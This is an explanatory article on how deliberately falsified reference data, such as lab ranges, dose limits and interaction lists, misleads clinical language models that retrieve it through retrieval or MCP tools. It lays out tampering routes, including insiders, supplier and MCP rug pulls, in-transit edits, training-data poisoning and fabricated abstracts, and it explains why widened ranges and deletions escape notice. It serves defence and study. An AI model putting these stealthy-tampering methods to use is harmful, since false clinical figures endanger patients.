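# Corrupted reference data in clinical language models: how it misleads them and how it can be detected

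## What clinical language models look up, and why it matters

A clinical language model is a large language model that doctors, pharmacists, laboratory staff or patients use for medical questions, such as what a blood result means, whether two drugs interact harmfully, or how much of a medicine a child can safely take. In *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026) list interpreting laboratory reports among the current uses of AI in clinical chemistry, but they add that the evidence for many AI applications in the field is mainly retrospective or comes from a single institution's own validation.

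Answers to such questions often depend on reference data, the general medical facts that a system looks up to interpret a patient's case, such as normal ranges, dose limits and drug interactions. Reference data are separate from the patient's own record, which holds that person's results, diagnoses and prescriptions.

Models recall exact figures unreliably, so they increasingly look up reference data in outside sources before they answer, and their answers depend on the accuracy of those sources. Reference data is corrupted when someone deliberately falsifies an entry. A model that reads the falsified entry can misjudge a patient even when the patient's own results are accurate. Accidental faults, such as a typing mistake or a superseded guideline, also mislead models, but they count as errors or outdated entries, not as corruption.

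### How outside data reach a model

A language model answers using its learned knowledge and its input. Learned knowledge is what the model absorbed from its training text, and it stays fixed until somebody retrains the model. The input is the text the model receives with each request, including the question, the developer's instructions, and any documents that the surrounding software has added. If a user asks for the normal range of blood sodium, the model can answer from learned knowledge, or it can read the range from a laboratory report if the input contains one. The reply looks much the same either way.

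Retrieval fetches passages or records from an outside store and adds them to the model's input before it answers. *Lab-AI* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) describes a research system that tells patients the normal range for their test. Its store holds the "Normal Results" passages from MedlinePlus, the online health encyclopedia of the US National Library of Medicine. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of 3,072 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the software converts it the same way, finds the two passages whose numbers are closest, and gives them to the language model along with the question. Editing the store changes the answers without retraining the model. This is a large part of retrieval's appeal, since ranges and guidelines change, but it also means that anyone else who manages to edit the store can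 change the answers.

In a tool call, by contrast, the model itself sends a request to outside software, and the software's reply becomes part of the input. Glama's *MedData MCP Server*, an entry in a public directory of such tools, describes a typical tool that accepts two to ten drug or supplement names and returns the known interactions among them. According to the description, an empty reply means only that the underlying databases list no interaction, not that the combination is safe. A model could therefore misread a correct reply by treating an empty result as proof of safety.

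Until recently, developers had to build a separate connection for each database a model used. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in late 2024, replaces this custom work. The MCP specification distinguishes the host (the application that contains the model), the client (a connector inside that application) and the server (a service that offers data or functions). A server can offer tools, which are functions the model can run, and resources, which are data the model or the user can read. According to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), more than 10,000 public MCP servers were active by December 2025, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted the standard. That month, Anthropic transferred MCP to a fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source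 projects.

In a drug lookup, as Wolters Kluwer's *Exploring MCP* (2026) describes it, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks over several steps) sends its request through the MCP server, which retrieves the relevant content from the database behind it and returns it in a structured form that the agent can easily process. The MCP specification contains security principles, for instance that applications should treat a tool's description of itself as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. It also states that the protocol cannot enforce these principles and leaves enforcement to the people who build the applications. MCP defines how a dose limit reaches the agent, but the accuracy of the figure depends on whoever runs the server and the database.

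### Normal ranges, decision limits and critical values

Interpreting a laboratory result requires something to compare it with, usually the reference interval, also called the reference range or normal range. This is the range that holds the middle 95% of results in a defined healthy population. Timbrell (2024) describes the standard procedure in *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry*. A laboratory recruits at least 120 healthy people, tests them, and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of their results as the lower and upper limits. With 120 people, 114 fall inside the interval, three below it and three above it.

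About one healthy person in 20 therefore has a result outside the interval. The chance of at least one such result grows with the number of tests. If each of *n* independent tests has a probability *p* of giving a result outside the interval, all the results fall inside with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For ten tests and *p* = 0.05 that is 0.60, so about four healthy people in ten would have at least one abnormal result. Real tests are not independent, as Timbrell notes, so this figure is only a guide. Still, a result just outside the interval is a weak signal, as clinicians know, and a result far outside is a stronger one.

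The choice of the middle 95% has no special theoretical justification. Timbrell mentions a proposal to use 99.9% instead, which would spare many healthy people a false alarm but would require much better data on where the limits lie. Nobody can work out a reference limit from first principles, so somebody has to measure it in a particular group of people and everyone else has to look it up. The limits also usually differ between groups. Wang and colleagues, for example, cite normal red blood cell counts of 4.7 to 6.1 million per microlitre for men and 4.2 to 5.4 million for women. Martin-Riera, Gabriel-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Calculation of reference intervals using an indirect approach from laboratory database*, say that 120 healthy people are required for every such subgroup and that each laboratory is responsible for its own intervals, which is one reason why intervals legitimately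 differ from place to place.

Both people and software act on these numbers. Laboratory computer systems use reference intervals to attach comments to results, hold back suspicious results for review, and order follow-up tests, such as a second thyroid test when the first falls outside its interval. Printed reports normally show the interval beside the result. *Post-analytical laboratory work*, a set of national recommendations from Croatia, requires either a reference interval or a decision limit beside the result of every test.

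A clinical decision limit is the value at which clinicians make a diagnosis or change a treatment. For example, doctors use a decision limit for glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar, to diagnose diabetes. Researchers derive these limits from patient outcomes, not from the spread of results among healthy people. *Diagnosis Based on Population Data versus Personalized Data* explains that a reference interval shows how unusual a result would be in a healthy person, but recognising a disease requires data from people who have it. A decision limit is usually a single cut-off rather than a range, and the same test can have several, one for each clinical question. If a substance rises in disease, a lower cut-off catches more of the people who are sick (higher sensitivity) but wrongly labels more healthy people as sick (lower specificity).

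A critical value is a result so abnormal that it may signal an immediate threat to life. *Critical insights* traces the idea to George Lundberg in 1972. Laboratories telephone these results to the doctor instead of waiting for the doctor to find them. *National recommendations of the Working Group for Postanalytics*, also from Croatia, allows 30 minutes from the release of the report. Hospitals set their own thresholds. According to *The effect of laboratory critical value reporting on patient management*, pathologists and clinicians at Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok settle theirs by discussion every one to two years because there is no agreed standard. The Spanish hospital in *Assessment of a laboratory critical risk result notification protocol* requires a call for a blood glucose below 2.2 or above 25 mmol/L (millimoles per litre).

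Potassium is among the most common causes of these calls. *Analysis of laboratory critical values at a referral Spanish tertiary university hospital* (Arbiol-Roca, Corral-Comesaña and colleagues, 2018) counted 5,723 critical values in six months. Potassium accounted for 17.6% of them, just behind blood oxygen pressure at 17.7%.

### What a drug database holds

Drug databases provide a standard for checking prescriptions, as reference intervals do for blood tests. They list each medicine's usual and maximum doses, often by age, weight or kidney function. They also list other drugs that make it more dangerous or less effective (interactions) and conditions in which a patient should not take it (contraindications). Software uses the same data to catch duplicate therapy, where two prescriptions contain the same drug or closely related drugs.

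They also hold codes. A computer needs a product identifier to match "paracetamol" in a prescription to "acetaminophen" in a database. Health Samurai's *FDB*, documentation for connecting a health-records platform to one such database, lists the database's own drug identifiers alongside RxNorm, the US standard vocabulary for medicines, and SNOMED, an international clinical vocabulary, for allergies. If a code points to the wrong product, the software fetches a correct dose limit for the wrong drug.

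Two of the large commercial suppliers of drug data are First Databank (FDB) and Wolters Kluwer, which publishes Medi-Span. Their data were widely used long before language models. On its home page, *Drug Databases*, FDB claims more than 32,000 retail pharmacies and more than 3,500 non-federal US hospitals as users. Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health pushes deeper into agentic AI to tackle medication workflows* lists insurers, retail pharmacies and makers of electronic health records among Medi-Span's users. A single entry can therefore affect many prescriptions. Both companies have now opened these databases to AI agents.

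### How far models already depend on such sources

Wolters Kluwer (2026) announced on 13 February that selected AI developers could use an MCP server for Medi-Span. The company promises validated drug content, "drug dosing guardrails" and decision logic, and describes the server as groundwork for Medi-Span Expert AI, a larger product it was still planning. A company vice-president told Fierce Healthcare that the first uses could include looking up medicines, screening for interactions and duplicate therapy, and validating medication orders.

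FDB had advertised its own server by the end of 2025. Pennic (2026) reported its general availability on 3 April 2026 in *FDB Launches MedProof MCP to Ground AI Agents in Clinical Drug Knowledge*. One early adopter is Artera, a communications platform whose customers serve over 100 million patients. FDB also plans an agent that turns a spoken consultation into a structured prescription, so the database would be used to draft orders as well as check them.

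The same report repeats a common selling point, that access to the database virtually eliminates the risk of a model inventing a dose or an interaction. That may well be close to true, but database access does not protect against false entries in the database, because a model that faithfully repeats what it retrieves will repeat those too.

Other suppliers have done the same. AMBOSS's *Newsroom* describes an MCP server for the company's medical reference works, and DrugBank's *Trust Center* covers MCP integrations with its drug data. Vaidya and Hughes (2026) reported in *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making* that clinicians gained a chatbot in November 2026 that draws on Mayo Clinic's medical knowledge base across more than 35 specialties. MCP also carries patients' own data. Pennic (2026) describes a connection that lets people link their medical records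 to a chatbot in *athenahealth Launches athenaPatient MCP to Bridge Official Patient Records into Anthropic’s Claude*. A model with both kinds of connection can take a patient's test result from one server and the reference range for judging it from another.

The case for having models look up reference data rests on how badly they do without it, and Lab-AI provides early figures. The system first checks whether the reference range for a test depends on a factor such as age, sex or pregnancy, and if it does, asks the user for that information. It then retrieves the range that applies. Wang and colleagues tried it on 122 laboratory tests, 40 of which had ranges that depended on such factors, and wrote 212 questions to cover the combinations. The erythrocyte sedimentation rate, a marker of inflammation, needed four questions to cover women and men over and under 50.

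| Questions about normal ranges | GPT-4-turbo alone | GPT-4-turbo with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Range depends on age, sex or another factor (130) | 47 correct | 130 correct |
| One range for everybody (82) | 44 correct | 81 correct |
| All questions (212) | 91 correct | 211 correct |

The single miss with retrieval was a stain for bacteria where the normal result is "none found" and the model replied "N/A".

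Wang and colleagues scored the unaided model leniently, accepting any answer that matched one of several respected references. The model with retrieval had to match MedlinePlus exactly, but it also had the MedlinePlus passage in its input, so its score of 211 out of 212 mostly measures faithful copying. If MedlinePlus had printed a false range, the same scoring would have marked that range as correct. GPT-4-turbo is also an old model by now, so its 43% is weak evidence of how well current models would do without retrieval.

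*Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) covered more recent research from Doximity, a clinical AI company. Doximity reported that general-purpose models still make many dosing errors and that its own dose-checking tool does better. Because Doximity competes with those models, its comparison calls for some caution. It is still plausible that general-purpose models do worse, which would explain why developers prefer to have a model look up a dose rather than recall it.

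### A true result and a false limit

A patient with a blood potassium of 6.4 mmol/L needs urgent attention, because too much potassium can cause a fatal disturbance of heart rhythm. The reference interval is 3.5 to 5.0 mmol/L, so the result is 1.4 above the upper limit, which is nearly the width of the whole interval. One healthy person in 20 has a result slightly outside the interval, but 6.4 is much further out. If potassium in healthy people follows a bell curve, it is more than five standard deviations above the average.

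Now suppose that somebody has changed the stored upper limit from 5.0 to 6.5. The laboratory measures the sample correctly, and the patient types the correct result, 6.4, into a chat but leaves out the interval printed on the report. The model looks up the potassium range with a tool call and receives 3.5 to 6.5. Because 6.4 is within that range, the model tells the patient that the potassium is normal. It may add that there is no need to repeat the test or review any medicines, which would be sensible advice if the range were right.

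The patient's result is correct, but the upper limit of 6.5 is wrong. Rechecking the blood sample would not reveal the error, and neither would rechecking the comparison, since 6.4 is less than 6.5. The correct limit of 5.0 almost certainly appeared many times in the model's training text, so both figures are available to the model when it writes the answer.

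## What can be altered, and who is in a position to alter it

The potassium limit of 6.5 is corrupted reference data because somebody deliberately changed it to a false value. This applies whether they changed it in the publisher's database, in a hospital's copy, or in a message on its way to the model. A deliberately removed entry also counts, because people and software tend to assume that a drug database is complete.

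Security researchers use a similar concept, data tampering. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues attacks on systems that use MCP, defines it to include cases where an attacker changes what a tool delivers but keeps the format valid, so that the agent acts on "corrupted but plausible data". Its examples are financial prices and navigation results, but the definition would also cover a dose limit. Because the format is valid, software that only checks whether a reply has the right fields, with numbers where numbers belong, will accept 6.5 as readily as 5.0.

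### Other causes of the same wrong answer

Several other faults could cause a model to tell the patient with a potassium of 6.4 that the result is normal, and each needs a different repair.

Somebody may have poisoned the training data by planting false text in it. If enough of that text gave 6.5 as the upper limit, the model might repeat the figure without looking anything up. Alber and colleagues tested such an attack in 2025 with medical misinformation. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026) and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are often enough for an attack to succeed, however large the training set. Attacks typically succeeded on at least 60% of inputs that contained the attacker's trigger, but most of the experiments used general laboratory benchmarks rather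 than hospital systems. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, an insider slips 100 to 200 biased examples into the feedback that a hospital uses to adapt a model, and the model learns to favour particular medicines.

These figures do not apply to data that a model looks up. One false entry is enough to mislead the model if it retrieves that entry. Correcting the error is also much easier, since nobody has to retrain the model.

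An injected instruction is a command hidden in the data. The potassium entry might give the true range, 3.5–5.0 mmol/L, and then add a sentence telling the model to call every result normal. A filter that scans incoming text for commands might catch that sentence, but it would miss a false range such as "3.5–6.5 mmol/L" because the range contains no command.

A falsified patient record leads the model to compare a wrong result with a correct reference range. If someone changes 6.4 to 4.6 in the chart, the model correctly reports that 4.6 is normal. Abtahi and colleagues mention altered health records as a way to manipulate AI agents. A second blood test would expose a falsified result, but it would not expose a false reference range.

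A technician who accidentally types 6.0 instead of 5.0 can cause the same consequences for a patient as someone who makes that change deliberately. But accidents produce all sorts of values, including absurd ones such as 50, while a person acting deliberately can choose a figure that looks ordinary and may re-enter it after someone corrects it.

Software can misread a source that contains no errors. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* (Prictor, 2022) builds a legal scenario on a case report from the United States. A drug database correctly sorts certain blood-pressure medicines into alpha-blockers, beta-blockers and drugs that have both effects. A programmer wrongly assumes that the drugs with both effects also appear in the other two groups. The software therefore does not count a heart-attack patient's existing medicine as a beta-blocker and recommends adding one. In Prictor's version, the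 patient dies of an overdose.

Finally, the model may have invented the figure, either without looking anything up or by writing 6.5 when the tool returned 5.0. If someone kept a log of what the tool returned, it can be used to determine whether this happened.

### When a moved limit changes the reading

Moving a limit is the simplest alteration, and it affects fewer readings than one might expect. If the true interval is [*L*, *U*] and the altered one is [*L′*, *U′*], a reading changes from abnormal to normal, or the reverse, only when the result lies in just one of the two intervals.

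The table applies this rule to four potassium results, in mmol/L. One alteration raises the upper limit to 6.5, as before, and the other lowers it to 4.0.

| Result | True range, 3.5–5.0 | Altered to 3.5–6.5 | Altered to 3.5–4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | normal | normal | **high** |
| 5.6 | high | **normal** | high |
| 6.4 | high | **normal** | high |
| 7.0 | high | high | high |

The bold entries are the flips. Raising the limit makes the results of 5.6 and 6.4 appear normal. A result of 7.0 still appears high, but it is now only 0.5 above the limit instead of 2.0, so a model might describe a dangerous potassium level as slightly raised. The flip rule covers only the label, not the degree of urgency, and it assumes that the model accepts the range it receives.

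Raising the upper limit for potassium would attract much less attention than lowering it. Suppose again that potassium in healthy people follows a bell curve, with 2.5% of them above 5.0. Raising the limit to 6.5 changes the result for those 2.5%, who are now correctly labelled normal, and for practically no other healthy person. The harm falls on patients whose potassium really is too high. Lowering the limit to 4.0 would newly label about 72% of healthy people as high, which a laboratory would probably notice within a day. A range that is too wide can stay in use much longer, because most of the answers it produces are still right.

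The same reasoning applies to a maximum dose, which is an interval where only the upper limit matters. If the true maximum is 10 mg and the stored one is 15 mg, only orders above 10 mg and up to 15 mg wrongly pass. It also applies to critical values. At the Spanish hospital that telephones doctors about a blood glucose above 25 mmol/L, a stored threshold of 30 would leave the result on the report unchanged, but nobody would phone the doctor about a glucose of 27.

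### Units, patient groups and dose frequencies

Changing a unit changes the value of a limit but leaves its digits the same. Laboratories report vitamin D in either nanograms per millilitre or nanomoles per litre, and 20 ng/mL is about 50 nmol/L. If somebody relabels a lower limit of 20 ng/mL as 20 nmol/L, a patient with 30 nmol/L is reclassified from deficient to normal. The new limit looks plausible because the two units differ by a factor of only 2.5. The units for glucose differ by a factor of 18, so relabelling a range of 70 to 99 mg/dL as mmol/L would make a healthy fasting result of 5 mmol/L look impossibly low, and even a hurried reader would probably notice the error.

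Another alteration assigns a genuine range to the wrong patients. In the red blood cell ranges that Wang and colleagues cite, the lower limit is 4.7 million per microlitre for men and 4.2 million for women. If somebody swaps the two labels, a man with a count of 4.4 million appears normal when his count is actually low, and the model may not mention possible anaemia. A woman with the same count gets a needless warning. A check that only confirms that the range appears in a respected textbook would pass both entries, because both ranges do. Small changes are also somewhat harder to detect because ranges legitimately differ between laboratories.

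How often a medicine is taken can matter more than the size of each dose. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis and other autoimmune diseases take methotrexate once a week. Changing "weekly" to "daily" in its entry multiplies the weekly total by seven but leaves the tablet strength and the size of each dose correct.

Accidents show how dangerous this mistake is. NABP, the US National Association of Boards of Pharmacy, describes a patient who died after a pharmacy received a prescription for 20 mg of methotrexate daily instead of weekly, which is 140 mg a week instead of 20. The pharmacy's software allowed the pharmacist to bypass a high-dose alert. According to the UK medicines regulator's *Methotrexate once weekly for autoimmune diseases*, errors that lead to an overdose have occurred at every step of treatment, including prescribing and dispensing, and some have been fatal. Software layout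 can contribute to the error. Patient Safety Solutions' *Methotrexate Again With a Twist* (2022) cites a warning from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices that some ordering systems offer common methotrexate doses in both daily and weekly versions. A clinician may choose the first one with the right number of milligrams and overlook the frequency.

Nobody had tampered with reference data in these cases, as far as the accounts show. In the case NABP describes, an alert appeared and was bypassed. Such an alert depends on a stored dose limit, and if somebody had altered that limit to allow daily treatment, the pharmacist would have seen no warning. Prictor describes a similar but accidental failure at a hospital in Korea. Nine orders above the maximum dose went through despite new software meant to block excessive doses of high-risk medicines. Staff found and corrected an error in the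 program, and the problem did not recur.

### Why a deletion is harder to notice

A deleted entry can be harder to notice than a false one because it leaves no statement for somebody to question. For example, the antifungal drug fluconazole can increase the effect of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, enough to cause serious bleeding. If somebody removes that interaction from a database, a query about the two drugs returns an empty list. This looks routine because a correct database also returns an empty list for most pairs of drugs, which have no known interaction.

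The best evidence on missing warnings comes from older, rule-based software that shows alerts to doctors. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigates four accidental failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One alert reminded doctors to check the thyroid function of patients who had taken amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, for at least a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert, which kept checking for code 40.

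The fault had no visible effect at first, because patients who already took amiodarone kept the old code in their records and their doctors still got reminders. New patients had the new code, but the alert would not have applied to them for another year. After that, the number of alerts declined slowly as new patients replaced old ones. One of the investigators discovered the fault in February 2013, when the alert did not appear during an attempt to demonstrate it to colleagues. The alert had fired 23,519 times in the meantime, while a statistical model based on the periods before and after the fault predicted 33,293, so about 9,774 alerts were missing. The number of patients affected is smaller, because one patient can trigger the same alert repeatedly.

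A reminder to test two-year-olds for lead failed for 850 days, and an estimated 176,708 alerts did not appear. Wright and colleagues discovered the failure only because the amiodarone case had prompted them to plot the history of all 201 active alerts. Users complained much sooner about alerts that should not have appeared. After a software upgrade at the same hospital, a healthy two-month-old boy's record filled with reminders for mammograms and cholesterol tests, and many users reported the problem immediately.

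One of the four failures, unlike the others, produced too many alerts. The hospital relied on an external service to look up which drugs belonged to which class. After a server restart, the service began returning no drugs for the antiplatelet classes, which include aspirin, as if someone had accidentally deleted the entries. The alert rule recommended an antiplatelet drug for any patient with coronary artery disease who did not seem to be taking one, so it fired 94,343 times in 19 days, against an expected 24,751. Users reported the fault almost at once, but the staff took several weeks to find and repair the cause.

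Deleting reference data can trigger alerts or suppress them, depending on the rule. A rule that triggers an alert when it finds no match will do so constantly if its list is emptied. Checks for interactions, contraindications and duplicate therapy trigger an alert only when they find a match, so emptying their lists switches them off. A language model asked whether two drugs are safe together also gets no warning from an empty list, and it may turn the empty reply into a reassuring paragraph.

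A later case series, Wright, Nelson and colleagues' *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (2022), suggests the same. Several of its nine faults produced unnecessary alerts, and annoyed users exposed three of these faults through the comments they left when overriding the alerts. One of the silent faults involved varenicline, which people take by mouth to stop smoking. When a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes came onto the market, the software classed it as a stop-smoking drug, so an alert stopped recommending treatment for smokers who used the spray. An investigator discovered this after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray and wondering how the hospital's lists would handle it.

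The frequency of such failures is less certain. In a survey that accompanied the Boston cases, 27 of 29 chief medical information officers said their organisations had experienced at least one decision support malfunction, and 18 reported malfunctions linked to changes in data codes or fields. The sample was small and not representative, and people who have had trouble with such systems may be more likely to respond.

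### Insiders and the systems that load updates

Each of these alterations requires access to some point between the person who establishes a medical fact and the text that the language model receives, but not to the model itself.

The staff who maintain the reference data have the most direct access to it. They include the laboratory specialists who set reference intervals and the pharmacists who adapt a commercial drug database to their own hospital. Anyone who steals one of their accounts can make the same changes. Abtahi and colleagues also treat routine insider access as the main threat, although their subject is training data. Their insiders include radiology technicians, pathology staff and data analysts, who contribute data as part of their jobs and need no special control over the computer system. Possible motives range from sabotage to personal profit. They label their eight scenarios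 as projections, and their estimates of how long detection would take, often 6 to 12 months, are expert judgements rather than measurements.

A hospital may be unable to trace an insider's edit. When Wright and colleagues investigated the lead-testing alert, the log in which staff had to record every rule change showed no change to that rule since 2006. They then found a little-known automatic log that contained edits from the relevant period, but a software fault made it impossible to reconstruct their order or dates. They had old backup tapes restored and compared the rule before and after the failure. Somebody had added two conditions, about the patient's sex and smoking status, that no patient could satisfy. The investigators suspected that a staff member had opened the wrong rule by mistake, but they could not establish what had happened, and a deliberate change might have left the same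 traces.

Software loads most of the drug data that hospitals use, and as Wright and colleagues noted in 2022, entries for new medicines often arrive daily or weekly. Somebody who controls the update file, or the program that loads it, can therefore change the data a hospital's systems look up, even without an account on any clinical system. Staff cannot realistically read every line of every update.

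In the varenicline case, a single new entry affected an alert that nobody had edited. The entry was true, but the hospital had defined its list of stop-smoking drugs by ingredient, so the loading software added the nasal spray to the list automatically. The harm came from a connection between two lists that the people maintaining them had not thought about. An attacker who understood such connections could affect an alert by changing something that seems unrelated to it, though this would take more knowledge of the hospital's systems than altering a number.

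### Suppliers and MCP servers

A change made at a supplier reaches all its customers. The closest case that Abtahi and colleagues analyse is a poisoned medical model that a vendor sells to hospitals, which they estimate could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once. Corrupted drug data can spread further, because FDB's database alone serves many pharmacies and hospitals. Large suppliers presumably guard their databases better than a small hospital guards its own copy, so an attack through a supplier is harder, but it does more damage if it succeeds.

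MCP lets much smaller suppliers take part. In *Systematization of Knowledge*, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) describe several kinds of adversary, including developers who publish deceptive servers from the start, attackers who insert tampered installers or updates into the supply of genuine ones, and insiders who misuse servers they can legitimately access. An attacker can also register a server that imitates a trusted one. If a hospital's software connects to the imitation, every answer may come back in the expected format but with some figures changed.

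A server that passes a check before approval can still become harmful later. In what security researchers call a rug pull, the operator waits until people trust the server and then changes what it does. Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out that a registry can judge only the fixed description a developer submits, while the harmful behaviour appears later, when the tool is running. For reference data, the operator would not need to change the software. A drug server could give correct dose limits during the hospital's tests and false ones a month later, under the same name and description.

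The closest confirmed case of deliberate corruption came from a supplier, though it did not involve an AI model. Practice Fusion made electronic health record software that displayed advice to doctors during consultations. According to the US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (January 2020), the company admitted soliciting nearly $1 million from a major opioid company for an alert about pain treatment. Both companies expected the alert to make doctors prescribe more extended-release opioids, and the opioid company's marketing department helped design it.

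The government alleged that Practice Fusion had thirteen other arrangements with pharmaceutical companies. The drug companies allegedly helped choose the guidelines behind an alert and decide which patients would trigger it, and in some cases wrote the text. According to the Department of Justice, the alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. Between 2014 and 2019, doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing them. Practice Fusion admitted only the opioid arrangement, and the civil settlement did not determine whether the other allegations were true.

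The people behind this commercial scheme controlled the product, so they did not have to break into anything. They corrupted its advice rather than a stored number such as a dose limit. There seems to be no public record of anyone deliberately falsifying a laboratory range or drug entry that a clinical language model then used. This is only slightly reassuring, because hospitals took years to notice accidental faults with similar effects and might not recognise a deliberate one if they found it.

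### Messages between systems

Even if the supplier's database and the hospital's copy are both correct, the data can be altered in transit. A laboratory system commonly sends a reference interval with each result. Somebody who can alter the message, on the network or in the software that translates between systems, could change the interval and leave the result alone. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe the equivalent attack on MCP, in which an attacker between client and server changes a tool's reply without either detecting it.

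They also judged, from how each of 13 existing security tools works, which attacks it could in principle stop, but did not test the tools by attacking them. Ten of the tools covered none of the attacks on the connection between client and server, and the best covered half. Ordinary encryption and authentication also protect connections, so the figures do not mean that most connections are open to tampering. The figures do suggest that the makers of MCP security tools have concentrated on other threats, chiefly malicious tool descriptions.

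Safety checks can fail when wrong data passes between systems. *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), describes an error that arose while the VA was replacing its health record system. Each medicine has a unique number. Hospitals with the new system sent these numbers to a central store, and hospitals with the old system used them to check new prescriptions against the drugs a patient already took. A coding error attached wrong numbers to prescriptions that went through the VA's mail-order pharmacies, which fill about 80% of its outpatient prescriptions. As a result, checks for interactions, allergies and duplicate orders did not work as intended.

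The faulty numbers went back to October 2020, and staff discovered them on 31 March 2023. The software company installed a correction a week later, but it applied only to new prescriptions. VA OIG found that the stored data of about 120,000 patients were still wrong more than six months afterwards. Investigators also found errors in how medicine and allergy data were transmitted. The VA could not tell which patients these errors had affected, so it treated everyone with a prescription or an allergy recorded under the new system, about 250,000 people, as at risk. It did not know whether anyone had been harmed.

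The wrong numbers were part of the patients' records, and the reference data on interactions may have been accurate. But a drug check needs both, and it fails in the same way if either points to the wrong product. The testers had confirmed beforehand that data travelled from the new system to the central store, but they had not confirmed that the data were still correct when a hospital with the old system used them.

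### Published literature

The last route requires no access to a hospital or supplier. Some systems build their medical knowledge automatically from published papers, so an attacker only has to publish one. The best-known demonstration is Scorpius, a program that Yang, Xu and colleagues presented in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024).

The target was a knowledge graph, a network that links drugs, diseases and genes through relationships that software has extracted from papers. The graph came from 3,818,528 papers and contained 16,468 drugs and 5,379 diseases. Researchers use such graphs to look for drugs that might treat a disease, and other software ranks all the drugs by how relevant each seems to that disease. In the imagined attack, someone who wants to promote one drug uploads a fabricated paper, for example to a preprint server, where papers appear before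 peer review.

Yang and colleagues first tested how sensitive the rankings were by adding a single false link between a drug and a disease directly to the graph. This raised the share of promoted drugs in the top ten for the disease from 1.9% to 64.3%. They then used Scorpius to generate a fake abstract with ChatGPT and a smaller biomedical language model, and mixed it with the real ones. A single abstract moved the drug from the top 1,000 to the top ten for 71.3% of drug–disease pairs.

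Rare and new drugs were easier to promote, presumably because the graph held less genuine evidence about them. A graph built from preprints was more vulnerable than one of the same size built from peer-reviewed papers, and larger graphs with more kinds of information were less vulnerable. A strict filter for suspicious links weakened the attack considerably. Screening the abstracts with GPT-4 worked less well: 78.2% of the fabricated ones passed even at its strict setting. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might screen better, but it would also write more convincing abstracts.

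Scorpius changed the ranking of possible treatments but did not alter a dose or a normal range, and no model used the poisoned graph to answer a question about a patient. A reference interval in an edited database would be much harder to alter, since one new abstract is unlikely to persuade an editor to change the limit for potassium. That editorial check is missing when a model searches preprints itself.

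## When a surprising reference value should be doubted

A reference value can be surprising because somebody has falsified it or because it is correct at one laboratory but unusual elsewhere. The model should reject a false value and use an unusual but correct one, but the same number can be either. For example, an upper potassium limit of 5.3 mmol/L is false at a hospital whose real limit is 5.0, but correct at the many hospitals that use 5.3. No laboratory is likely to use 6.5 for adults, so the model should doubt that limit whatever its source.

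### Why honest ranges differ

Different instruments and chemicals can give different numbers for the same blood sample, so each method needs its own reference interval. Higgins (2009), in *Reference intervals (2)*, gives an example from international laboratory guidelines in which a laboratory replaces method *x* with method *y* and tests the same patients' samples with both. The results fit the line *y* = 1.57*x* − 0.832, so the old interval of 50–150 becomes 78–235. The new upper limit is correct even though it is 57% higher. Hormone tests also vary for historical reasons. According to *Impact of Variation between Assays and Reference Intervals*, individual laboratories developed most of them in-house for local patients, and people realised only gradually that different populations and methods needed different ranges.

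Normal values also differ between patients. Newborn babies have more potassium in their blood than adults, and an upper limit near 6 is ordinary for them. Pregnancy dilutes the blood, so doctors accept a lower level of haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen). *Establishment and verification of reference intervals for blood cell analysis* found that, at extremely high altitude, the interval for platelets agreed with the national range but most other blood-count intervals did not. The number also depends on the unit, since a haemoglobin of 14 g/dL is the same as 140 g/L.

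The best figures on how much laboratories disagree come from a College of American Pathologists survey of 163 US laboratories, published as *The origin of reference intervals* (2007). Higgins gives the spread of the limits they used for adults:

| Upper limit of normal | Lowest | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium (mmol/L) | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
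| Calcium (mg/dL) | 9.6 | 10.1 | 10.2 | 10.5 | 10.8 |
| Thyroid-stimulating hormone (mIU/L) | 3.00 | 4.20 | 4.94 | 5.60 | 6.00 |
| Haemoglobin, women (g/dL) | 13.5 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 18.0 |

Most laboratories had similar reference intervals, but some pairs of intervals did not overlap. A haemoglobin of 13.8 g/dL in a woman was "low" at one laboratory and "high" at another. Of 1,271 adult intervals, 40 (3.1%) had at least one limit that was a statistical outlier, and the investigators could not link these outliers to any particular practice.

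In one survey, only about half the laboratories had tested healthy people to check their adult reference intervals. The others relied on manufacturers, textbooks or colleagues, and one had not validated its intervals for at least 22 years. The survey is old, but according to *Verification of harmonized reference intervals in Croatia*, most laboratories still take their intervals from manufacturers, expert groups or the literature and then verify them.

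The usual way to verify a reference interval is quite weak. As Higgins describes it, the laboratory tests 20 healthy people and accepts the interval if no more than two of them fall outside it. A correct interval, which excludes 5% of healthy people, passes on the first attempt about 92% of the time. If someone raises the upper potassium limit to 6.5, only the lowest 2.5% of healthy people fall outside, and the false interval passes about 99% of the time. The test can detect an interval that is too narrow but not one that is too wide, because that would require testing sick people.

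### Intervals fitted to one patient

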